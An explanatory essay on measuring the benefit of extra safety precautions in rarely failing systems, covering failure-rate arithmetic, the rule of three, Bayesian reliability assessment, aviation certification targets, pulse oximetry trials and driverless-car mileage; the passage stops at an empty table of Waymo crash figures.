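# Can the Benefit of Further Precautions Be Measured Once a System Is Already Fairly Safe?

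## What it means to measure a precaution's benefit

A precaution is any measure that makes failure or harm less likely, such as a test, a repair, a rule, a monitor, or a backup. Safety engineers can measure its benefit by the number of failures it prevents. If a system fails once in a million uses and a precaution halves that rate, the precaution prevents one failure in every two million uses. This is easy to calculate for anyone who knows the failure rates with and without the precaution. But when a system seldom fails, there are few or no failures to count, so usually nobody knows either rate, and it is hard to say how much one more precaution adds.

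The arithmetic needs some names. The baseline failure rate is how often the system fails before anyone adds the precaution (one in a million uses). The relative reduction is the share of those failures that the precaution removes (one half). Their product is the absolute benefit, the number of failures that the precaution prevents per unit of use:

absolute benefit = baseline failure rate × relative reduction = 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per use

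A relative reduction in failures means little without the baseline failure rate. Halving the failure rate of a system that fails once in a million uses prevents one failure in every two million uses. Halving the rate of a system that fails once in a hundred uses prevents one in every two hundred, which is ten thousand times as many. The benefit also depends on how often the system is used. If people use the one-in-a-million system ten million times a day, the precaution prevents five failures a day, but if they use it once a day, it prevents one failure in about 5,500 years.

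The right unit for measuring failures depends on how a system is used. For equipment that continuously controls a dangerous process, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a rate of failures over time. A protective system, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, has to act only when something else has gone wrong, so the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when the plant needs it. The choice of unit can also change how small a number looks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which comes to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input for a program that handles ten inputs a second.

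A program does not wear out, but Butler and Finelli argue that it can still have a failure rate because its inputs arrive by chance. A program with a mistake in it gives right answers until its surroundings supply an input that exposes the mistake, so from outside the failures look random. The mistake is a fault, a defect in the system, and the failure is the harmful event when the defect takes effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, adds a step between the two called the error, a wrong internal state that may or may not reach the outside. The paper calls a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. A system can therefore carry many faults and almost never fail, and removing a fault that would have stayed dormant for the system's whole life prevents no failures.

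Engineers often have to justify their trust in a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, contrasts this with certification by standards, where the applicant carries out prescribed activities and the argument connecting them to safety mostly stays unwritten. With a safety case, a reader can at least ask what a given precaution contributes to the conclusion.

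### Three doubts about one more precaution

Someone who doubts the value of a further precaution on a safe system may mean that its benefit is small. This is a claim to knowledge: the speaker has an estimate of the baseline, the estimate is low, and so even a precaution that removed every failure could not remove many. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults does some good, and one can say roughly how much. (It is not always negligible. With 5,000 copies of the program running, it comes to one error a year, and if each error could kill a hundred people the repair is well worth making.)

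The doubter may instead mean that the benefit could be real, even large, but that nobody can measure it. In this case, the failure rate without the precaution is itself uncertain. Suppose a system has run for a year without failing. Over the next year, a precaution that halves its failure rate and one that does nothing will most likely produce the same record of no failures. A year is too short to distinguish them, so that record is not evidence that the benefit is small.

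It may also be unclear whether a precaution helps or harms. In Rushby's example, designers add an automatic subsystem to detect and suppress fires in an airliner's cargo hold. They then have to consider what happens if the subsystem does not work reliably, and what new hazards it brings to the rest of the aircraft. Repairs can raise the same doubt. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large programs, after a very long history of fixes, reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to reduce the program's reliability as to improve it.

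People confuse small benefits, unmeasured benefits and possible harms, which call for different decisions. If a precaution's benefit is known to be small, one can weigh it against the cost and reasonably turn the precaution down. That reasoning doesn't work for an unmeasured benefit, because its size is unknown. A precaution that may do harm could be a bad idea even if it costs nothing.

### Chance in the world and uncertainty in the assessor

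A low probability of failure can describe two different situations. In the first, engineers know a protective system well, and it fails at random on one demand in 10,000. In the second, the system is new. Its assessor is 90 percent sure that it has no fault and will never fail, and assigns the other 10 percent to a fault that makes it fail on one demand in 1,000. Averaged over the assessor's uncertainty, the new system's probability of failure on demand is 0.1 × 0.001, which is also one in 10,000.

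A precaution that halves failures is expected to prevent one failure per 20,000 demands on either system. On the familiar system, it will prevent about that many, given enough demands. On the new one, it will most probably never prevent any, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it prevents one every 2,000 demands. The familiar system fails at random, and watching it for longer does not change that. The doubt about the new system comes from the assessor's limited knowledge, so evidence can reduce it without any change to the system.

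In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later look back at their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call the assessor's kind of doubt epistemic. They write that if they had to write the original again, the main change would probably be to emphasize this doubt more. They treat any statement about a system's reliability as a claim that the probability of failure on demand is below some figure, paired with a degree of confidence that the claim is true. With the same evidence about the same system, an assessor may be nearly certain of a modest claim and far from certain of an ambitious one.

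A precaution can change a system's failure rate or how confident an assessor may be in its safety. A working backup lowers the failure rate. An inspection that finds nothing wrong doesn't make the system less likely to fail, but it lets the assessor be more confident in it. That confidence can be very valuable, since it may settle whether a plant should run at all.

### Why "fairly safe" has no fixed threshold

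Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. How often a failure can acceptably occur depends on its consequences, and aviation regulators set different limits for different consequences. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, a failure that would significantly reduce safety margins should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour (one in 100,000) or less. For a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers, the figure is 10⁻⁷. For one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, it is 10⁻⁹, a hundred times lower.

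A precaution's benefit also depends on the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients even if it were only moderately dependable. They also mention a much stricter requirement, for a processor used in urban trains, whose probability of failure had to stay below 10⁻¹² per hour.

Butler and Finelli divide the range into bands, which are useful labels. The last column of the table converts their rates into time for a system that runs continuously.

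| Butler and Finelli's band | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | more than 10⁻³ | less than six weeks |
| Moderate reliability | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ | six weeks to about 1,100 years |
| Ultrareliability | fewer than 10⁻⁷ | more than about 1,100 years |

The boundaries are a convenience, as Butler and Finelli say themselves, and they do not mark the exact point where measurement stops. Later writers have looked for such a point, and many have credited Littlewood and Strigini with one, often a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any such limit and called it absurd to claim that the same limits apply to all systems. How much an assessor can show depends on the system, on the evidence that someone can collect about it, and on what engineers already know about systems of its type. (Their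 1993 paper does mention a ceiling of 10⁻⁴, but it comes from guidelines for the British nuclear industry on what to assume about safety-critical software. That may account for some of the confusion.)

A system can be considered fairly safe here when it fails so rarely that the people deciding on the next precaution will see few or no failures before they must decide, which makes the precaution's benefit hard to measure. Ultra-high dependability is the extreme case, where failure rates are so low that no feasible amount of testing can confirm them.

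### One failure in a billion flight hours

The debate about that extreme began with a number from aviation. According to the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s, working on the certification of Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10 percent of these to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one per ten million hours for all such failures together. Checking that target meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the target equally among them:

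10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The older European guidance, *System Design and Analysis* from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), acknowledges that the figure of a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft is an arbitrary assumption. The requirement of one in a billion thus applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the aircraft as a whole has a looser target. When the FAA (1982) first issued similar guidance in the United States, it explained that aircraft systems had become so complex that conventional analysis, tests and historical data did not always allow a responsible judgement about the effects of a failure. The one-in-a-billion figure has remained through several revisions. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the underlying regulation, and the guidance issued three days later keeps the Concorde values, with the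 warning that they are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is not unreasonable for one of an aircraft's many systems, because a whole fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini, citing earlier work by the statistician D. R. Miller, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not state the flying time, but Rushby's figure of 3,000 hours a year, from a similar calculation, gives about the same result. The fleet would fly 90 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of failures is 0.09, and the chance of at least one is just under 9 percent. If all hundred assumed conditions occurred at their limit, the same fleet would have about nine catastrophic failures. That is hard to reconcile with the FAA's wording, under which no such condition is expected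 to occur in the entire life of the aircraft type. Rushby's reconstruction fits the wording better because it assumes a fleet of only 100 aircraft, though he notes that recent types number in the thousands.

A precaution that makes one of these failure conditions half as likely would reduce the expected number of failures in the fleet over thirty years from 0.09 to 0.045. The number of such fleets that would go the thirty years without the failure would rise from about 91 in 100 to about 96, so nobody could tell from the history of a single fleet whether the precaution had worked.

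The JAA's guidance excludes software from its numerical methods on the ground that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kind of errors left in a program. It refers manufacturers instead to standards for careful development. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from an analysis of risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes. They argued that nobody can confirm ultra-high dependability in complex software before very long use, and that better statistics would not help much because the evidence is missing. Engineers might well achieve such dependability. The telephone switches of the American Bell system, for example, reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' down-time a year until a large outage in January 1990. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still stood, while some requirements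 had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and a newer reactor proposed for Britain needed 10⁻⁹.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached much the same conclusion in the same year. They held that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of ultrareliable software, whether it is a single program or several separately written versions that vote on each answer (the case for voting depends on whether the versions fail independently). They thought engineers therefore had to lower the requirement or give up experimental measurement, and they liked neither option. Whether engineers should keep using probabilities for such systems is still disputed. Butler and Finelli's most direct conclusion for choosing between precautions is that experiments can settle whether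 voting versions or mathematical proof of a program prevents more failures only in systems of low or moderate reliability. For an ultrareliable system, the choice has to rest on extrapolation from less reliable systems or on reasoning without experiment.

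## What failure-free operation can show

The simplest evidence about a system that seldom fails is a record of use without failures. The record puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, but halving that limit takes a record twice as long. When failures are very rare, the limit stays far above the true rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same probability p of failing on each use, and that one use has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes such a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a large p. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

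(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99 percent confidence, the number is 4.6. After 3,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small trials. If 20 patients try a treatment and none is harmed, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the rate of harm, and the rule of three gives 15 percent.

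Medical researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases in such a population anyway, so they added a comparison group.

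The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be much lower. A perfect system will pass 3,000 uses, and a system that fails once in 5,000 uses has a 55 percent chance of passing them too. If both pass, both get a bound of one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance favours the same rule for assigning a frequency to a side effect discovered only after a drug goes on sale. If nobody in the trials had the side effect, its assigned frequency is three divided by the number of trial patients, which can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

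### The chance of a longer run

Someone deciding whether to keep a system running may care less about its failure rate than about how long it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini estimated this in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, meaning how probable they think each possible failure rate is, and revises it as evidence comes in.

They considered a program that runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that its chance of surviving t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). They wanted a prior for an observer who knows nothing about λ. The usual candidate breaks down when the test produces no failures, because the revised beliefs no longer add up to a total probability of one. They therefore gave every possible rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance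 of surviving a further t hours over that belief gives

P(no failure in a further t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 hours and a chance of one in 1,001 of lasting another million. To get even odds on a billion hours, the observer has to watch it run for a billion hours. The formula is consistent with the rule of three, since the same beliefs leave a 5 percent chance that the failure rate is above 3/t₀.

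Littlewood and Strigini admit that the equal-weight prior is rather unrealistic. It treats a rate between zero and one failure an hour as just as likely as a rate between 1,000 and 1,001. Engineers usually have some reason to trust a program before they test it, such as experience with the methods used to write it. So Littlewood and Strigini also worked backwards. They considered a program that needed a median time to failure of a million hours and had passed 1,000 hours of testing, and asked what an observer would have had to believe beforehand to conclude that it met the requirement. With one suitable prior, the observer starts by giving the program a 45.8 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 50 percent. With another, the observer starts at 49.9 percent. The thousand hours of testing therefore add very little to the confidence the observer must already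 have.

### A life test for one failure in a billion missions

Butler and Finelli calculated what a direct test of an ultrareliable system would take. If a system may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, its mean time to failure is

10 ÷ −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Engineers can shorten the wait by running several copies side by side and replacing any that fail. With n copies, the expected time until r failures is 10¹⁰ × r/n hours. Butler and Finelli set r to one, which gives the shortest possible test. The middle column of the table gives their results. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, gives the time the copies would have to run without failure to support the same requirement with 95 percent confidence.

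| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure | Failure-free time for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

Even the middle column is too optimistic, because an estimate based on a single failure is very rough and leaves a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

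### Why the bound does not register a precaution

Suppose that a protective system fails on one demand in 100,000, but its engineers do not know this. They test it on 3,000 demands, see no failures, and get an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 demands. They then add a precaution that halves the failure rate, repeat the test, again see no failures, and get the same bound. The chance of seeing no failures was 97 percent before the change and 98.5 percent after it. If the precaution had doubled the failure rate instead, the chance would still have been 94 percent. A test without failures would have given the same bound in that case too, because the bound depends only on the number of failure-free demands.

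A precaution can even seem to make a system less safe. If the old version had handled 30,000 demands without failing, its bound was one in 10,000. The improved version's record starts from zero, so after 3,000 demands without a failure its bound is still ten times higher. Carrying over the old record would avoid this, but it requires confidence that the change did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair to a program can reduce its reliability by any amount. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by it.

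A clean record provides evidence about the precaution only once it is long enough that the system would probably have failed without it. In this example, the old version would have a 5 percent chance of surviving 300,000 demands, so a clean run of that length after the change would be decent evidence that something had improved. That run would require a hundred times as many demands as the engineers tested.

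### Where enough testing is possible

Engineers can test some rarely used systems much faster than demands arise in service. For example, a protective system may be required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. If the plant needs it once a year, 30,000 demands would take 30,000 years in service, but only three weeks in testing if engineers can simulate each demand and check the response in a minute. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives some nuclear protection systems as examples that suit this kind of test. Such a system starts from a fixed state, reacts to readings over a short period, and then resets, so one demand cannot affect the next. Even so, testing to the requirement for Sizewell B, one failure in ten million demands, would take 57 years at a minute per test, or about seven months with a hundred sets of test equipment.

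Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for their ten-hour mission. They assumed that testing one input takes a tenth of a second and varied how often the system receives an input in service. At ten inputs a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years. At one input an hour it drops to 31.7 years, and at one a month to 16 days. They did not expect lower input rates to help much in practice. The computers in a flight control system read their inputs ten times a second or faster, and the tester cannot change that. Systems that receive inputs less often usually need more computing for each one, which lengthens each test. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and this often takes longer than producing it.

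Large fleets gather experience faster than a laboratory can. A million copies of a product running continuously would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months. Fleets of aircraft are too small for this. The fleet of 1,000 airliners discussed earlier flies 90 million hours in thirty years, and if a particular failure never occurred, the upper bound on its rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 33 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The same arithmetic is used to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Fleet experience also comes too late to settle whether the first copies should go into service, because the people using them are already exposed to the risk.

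### What cheap testing leaves in doubt

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The number of tests required was therefore less of an obstacle than in 1993, but other doubts had become more important. The test harness, the equipment that feeds the program its simulated inputs, may be wrong. So may the test oracle, the person or program that decides whether each output is correct.

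If an oracle notices only half of all failures, at random, then a clean run of n tests supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, and engineers can compensate by running twice as many tests. But if it never recognises one kind of failure, perhaps because its designers misread the specification in the same way as the programmers, no number of tests can limit how often that kind might occur. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the oracle to detect every failure, including those masked by other failures. Medicine has the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

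A test predicts failures in service only if each kind of input comes up as often in the test as it will in use. Ladkin and Littlewood say that the two patterns have to be identical, not just similar. Their example is software that stops doing its critical job when a special combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. The maker's records of normal operation don't include this mode. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that could not have been predicted from the records, even though the inputs match in every other respect.

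A system can also depend on its surroundings in ways that nobody has thought of. In another of their examples, developers had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning, and they assured the assessors that their software had none. The assessors switched on a device that jams the satellite signals, and the software soon stopped working properly. Failure-free operation with the signals available would not have revealed this dependence, however long it continued.

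The demand for identical inputs, taken literally, rules out most operating histories. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who has logs of about a hundred million failure-free hours for an operating system, and they do not see how the client could show that future inputs will match the logged ones. Littlewood and Strigini were less strict in 1993. They pointed to industrial projects in which engineers had built realistic tests and later use had confirmed the predictions based on them, but they thought such predictions suited only fairly modest reliability goals.

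### Conservative Bayesian inference

Because the prior contributes so much to the answer, a careless choice can make a system look much safer than the evidence warrants. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk by having the assessor state only beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Many priors fit such a statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method takes, across all of them, the result that least supports the claim that the system is reliable enough.

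This caution can increase the testing required about tenfold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then keep only three facts from that prior: how much belief it gives to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. For the worst prior that fits those facts, the number rises to 46,861. The uniform prior spreads most of its belief over high failure probabilities, which a short test rules out. By their formula, the worst prior concentrates nearly all of its belief at about one failure in 4,200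 demands. A system with that failure rate just misses the requirement, and testing takes much longer to expose it.

An assessor with good reasons for confidence can need less testing than the rule of three. Let a be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure probability is at most some target t, and let b be the less demanding figure that the system has to meet. For a run of n demands without a failure, a result from Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, comes down to

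lowest justified confidence in b = a(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and needs 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000, about 8,300 demands without a failure are enough. The rule of three would require 30,000. But the assessor already had 90 percent confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure before the test. An inspection or a stricter development process that justified 95 percent confidence in that figure at the start would make the test unnecessary. A precaution can therefore make a large difference in this calculation, but its value comes from the assessor's judgement of the development evidence, and the test does not measure it.

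The formula assumes that the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. The 2026 paper also examines what happens when the assessor is not certain of this independence. The lowest justified confidence at first rises with each failure-free demand, but as the run gets longer, it eventually starts to fall towards zero. The fall occurs because a vehicle may spend a long time in easy conditions, where even an unreliable system can get through a very long run without failing. This result is a worst case, and the stronger the assessor's confidence in independence and in the system, the longer the record remains useful. Still, if the assessor cannot rule out that the test took place in easy conditions, extending it indefinitely does not compensate for that doubt.

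A single failure can undo the confidence built by a very long failure-free record. In the same paper, a safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. In one case, it makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure, enough to reach the required 95 percent confidence, and then fails once. Restoring that confidence takes roughly ten billion more failure-free decisions if the analysis ignores the type of failure, but about ten trillion if it takes the type into account. If the assessor has no evidence that both types occur at some minimum rate, then in the worst case confidence drops to zero and no further failure-free operation can restore it.

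Other researchers have used conservative inference to decide how quickly to put a system into wider use. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini on releasing vehicles in stages. Safe operation so far supports a prediction over a limited period ahead, and the predictions improve as experience accumulates. This approach suits a failure-free record, which supports short-term predictions better than long-term ones. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a year without failures gives a 92 percent chance of another month without one, but only a 9 percent chance of another ten years.

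Similar methods let assessors reuse earlier evidence after a system or its circumstances change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers changes in a vehicle's circumstances. When the system itself changes, some published methods assume that the new version is better than the old one. An assessor may have good reason to believe this, but a calculation that starts by assuming it provides no evidence that the precaution worked.

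## Comparing outcomes with and without a precaution

Evaluators can measure a precaution's effect by running some uses of the system with it and some without it, then counting the failures in each group. They need both groups because a record of the improved system alone doesn't show how it would have fared without the precaution. If the groups differ in nothing else, any difference too large to be due to chance is the precaution's effect. But this method needs failures to count, and a system that is already fairly safe has very few.

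### How many uses a comparison needs

Suppose that each group has n uses. Without the precaution, the system fails with probability p on each use. With it, the probability is p(1 − r), where r is the relative reduction. The expected difference between the two failure rates is therefore rp, but chance makes the observed difference vary. When failures are rare, the variance of the number of failures in a group is about equal to its mean, so the standard deviation of the difference is

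√[(p + p(1 − r)) ÷ n] = √[p(2 − r) ÷ n]

Researchers usually want no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when the precaution does nothing. The observed difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting the precaution's effect if it has one, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For this, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. Together, the two requirements give

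rp = 2.8 × √[p(2 − r) ÷ n], and so n = 7.84(2 − r) ÷ (r²p)

| Relative reduction | Uses in each group | If p is one in 1,000 | If p is one in a million | Expected failures without and with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.6/p | 10,600 | 10.6 million | 11 and 1 |
| 50% | 47/p | 47,000 | 47 million | 47 and 24 |
| 20% | 353/p | 353,000 | 353 million | 353 and 282 |
| 10% | 1,490/p | 1.49 million | 1.49 billion | 1,490 and 1,341 |

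The expected numbers of failures do not depend on p. To detect that a precaution halves the failure rate, researchers need to see about 70 failures, however long those take to arrive. (With as few failures as in the top row, the formula is only a rough guide.)

The comparison needs more uses of the system as the precaution's absolute benefit falls. A tenfold drop in benefit requires ten times as many uses if it comes from a tenfold lower baseline failure rate, but about 130 times as many if it comes from the precaution removing 5 percent of failures instead of 50 percent.

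Suppose engineers add a series of precautions, each of which halves the failure rate. The first reduces failures from one in 1,000 uses to one in 2,000. It therefore prevents one failure in every 2,000 uses, and testing it takes 94,000 uses, counting those with and without the precaution. The second prevents one failure in every 4,000 uses and takes 188,000 uses to test. The eleventh prevents one in about two million and takes 96 million uses to test. Although every precaution halves the failure rate, each prevents half as many failures as the one before and takes twice as many uses to test.

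### The trials of pulse oximetry

Anaesthesia in rich countries rarely kills anyone, and doctors have tested one of its standard precautions, the pulse oximeter, in a large randomised trial. The device measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin and gives early warning when there is too little (hypoxaemia). The trial, published by Moller and colleagues in 1993, included 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews it along with four smaller trials for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and evaluates medical evidence.

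Hospitals drew up their lists of planned operations before operating theatres were randomly assigned to use oximeters or not. For emergency cases, staff drew envelopes to decide. Monitoring continued until the patient left the recovery room. Staff knew which patients had an oximeter because they were meant to act on its readings, but the people who later assessed complications did not know.

The last column of the table gives the 95 percent interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the results, calculated from the published figures. The true intervals are probably a little wider, because whole theatres were randomly assigned rather than individual patients.

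| Outcome | 10,312 patients with oximetry | 10,490 patients without | Effects that the results allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoxaemia detected | 818 (7.9%) | 41 (0.4%) | 70 to 81 more per 1,000 patients |
| One or more complications | 10% | 9.4% | from 2 fewer to 14 more per 1,000 |
| Death in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% | from 2 fewer to 4 more per 1,000 |
| Death possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 | from 89% fewer to 4.5 times as many |

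Recorded hypoxaemia was higher with oximeters because staff without them overlooked most cases, which they had to notice by watching the patient or testing blood samples. In a smaller trial, the same Danish group put oximeters on every patient but hid the control patients' readings from the staff. Hypoxaemia in the recovery room was 1.5 to three times less common among the patients whose readings the staff could see. When a precaution also detects the problem it is meant to prevent, researchers have to measure both groups with the same instrument.

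Oximetry also changed how staff treated patients. They sent 13.3 percent of the monitored patients out of the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen, compared with 3.5 percent of the others. Yet the monitored patients had no fewer complications. Pedersen and colleagues note that the trial had 80 percent power to detect a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 percent, which requires about 6,100 patients in each group by the formula above. The interval includes a relative reduction of at most about 2 percent, so oximetry probably did not prevent a large share of complications in these hospitals.

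### Why "no difference" does not mean "no benefit"

The same trial gives almost no information about deaths from anaesthesia. There were three in one group and four in the other, so oximetry could have prevented nearly nine in ten of them or made them several times more common. The control group had about one such death per 2,600 patients. At that baseline, a trial would need about 123,000 patients in each group to detect a halving of the death rate, making it twelve times as large as this one.

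Anaesthetists had expected much more from monitoring. In an earlier analysis of anaesthetic accidents, reviewers judged that additional monitors could have prevented nearly 60 percent of the deaths and cases of brain damage. Pedersen and colleagues point out that such analyses had no control group and were probably biased towards bad outcomes, and they find the trials at odds with most anaesthetists' beliefs. They are right about complications in general, but the trial doesn't conflict with the belief about deaths due to anaesthesia, because a 60 percent reduction is well within the interval. The trial doesn't rule out a reduction of that size, though it gives no good reason to believe in one.

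In their main conclusions, Pedersen and colleagues write that they found no evidence of an effect on patients' outcomes, but their summary for lay readers says that oximetry "does not reduce the risk of complications or of dying after anaesthesia". The second claim is much stronger, and the data do not support it for deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness study, is more accurate. It explains that deaths around the time of surgery are so rare that none of the randomised trials had enough power to detect an effect on them.

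A real benefit can also be hard to detect in a broad total. Pedersen and colleagues describe a trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart and chest surgery. Lung problems sent 8 of the 589 continuously monitored patients back to intensive care, against 27 of the 630 others, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Transfers for any reason numbered 40 in the monitored group and 53 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most patients did well with or without the monitor, so including them diluted the measured effect on the few it could help.

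A narrower outcome can therefore reveal an effect with far fewer patients, but it can also mislead. Transfers for reasons other than lung problems were slightly more common among the monitored patients (32 against 26), so the monitor may have led nurses to send some patients back unnecessarily. Researchers who examine many narrow outcomes will also find some differences by chance. In the large Danish trial, staff detected poor blood supply to the heart in 12 patients with oximetry and 26 without. This difference would be impressive if the trial had examined only that outcome, but it examined many.

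These trials took place in Denmark and the United States, where standards of care were high. *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems*, a review of surgery in Africa, cites a study in which the death rate after surgery there was more than twice the global average. If an oximeter prevents the same share of deaths everywhere, a trial needs only a tenth as many patients where the death rate is ten times higher. Such a trial would be harder to justify ethically, because the control group would have to go without a device that is standard elsewhere. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trials published after 2006 and doubted that anyone would run another large one, because many anaesthetists in rich countries will no longer work without an oximeter.

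### How far a driverless car has to drive

Driverless cars allow a much larger comparison, between their crashes and those of the human drivers around them, who cover billions of miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher, which is another application of the rule of three.

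Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if they had a death rate 20 percent below the human one, detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take 11 billion miles of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 518 years to cover that distance. For a 5 percent improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Detecting a 20 percent reduction in more frequent outcomes would take much less driving, 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

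The formula for two equal groups gives an even larger distance for deaths, about 32 billion miles in each group. Kalra and Paddock got a lower figure mainly because they treated the human death rate as exactly known, and partly because they tested for a difference in only one direction. Treating the human rate as known removes half of the chance variation. This is a reasonable way to handle chance because so many human miles are on record. But they warn that the human rate is still uncertain, because drivers fail to report many crashes and injuries and because the rate changes over time.

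They concluded that developers could not show their cars to be safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds for small improvements and rare outcomes. But driverless cars have since gone into service, and the reported differences are much larger than 20 percent.

### Which differences are now visible

Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles on record, publishes its crash figures alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and include every crash of the given type, whoever was at fault.

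| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of average human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
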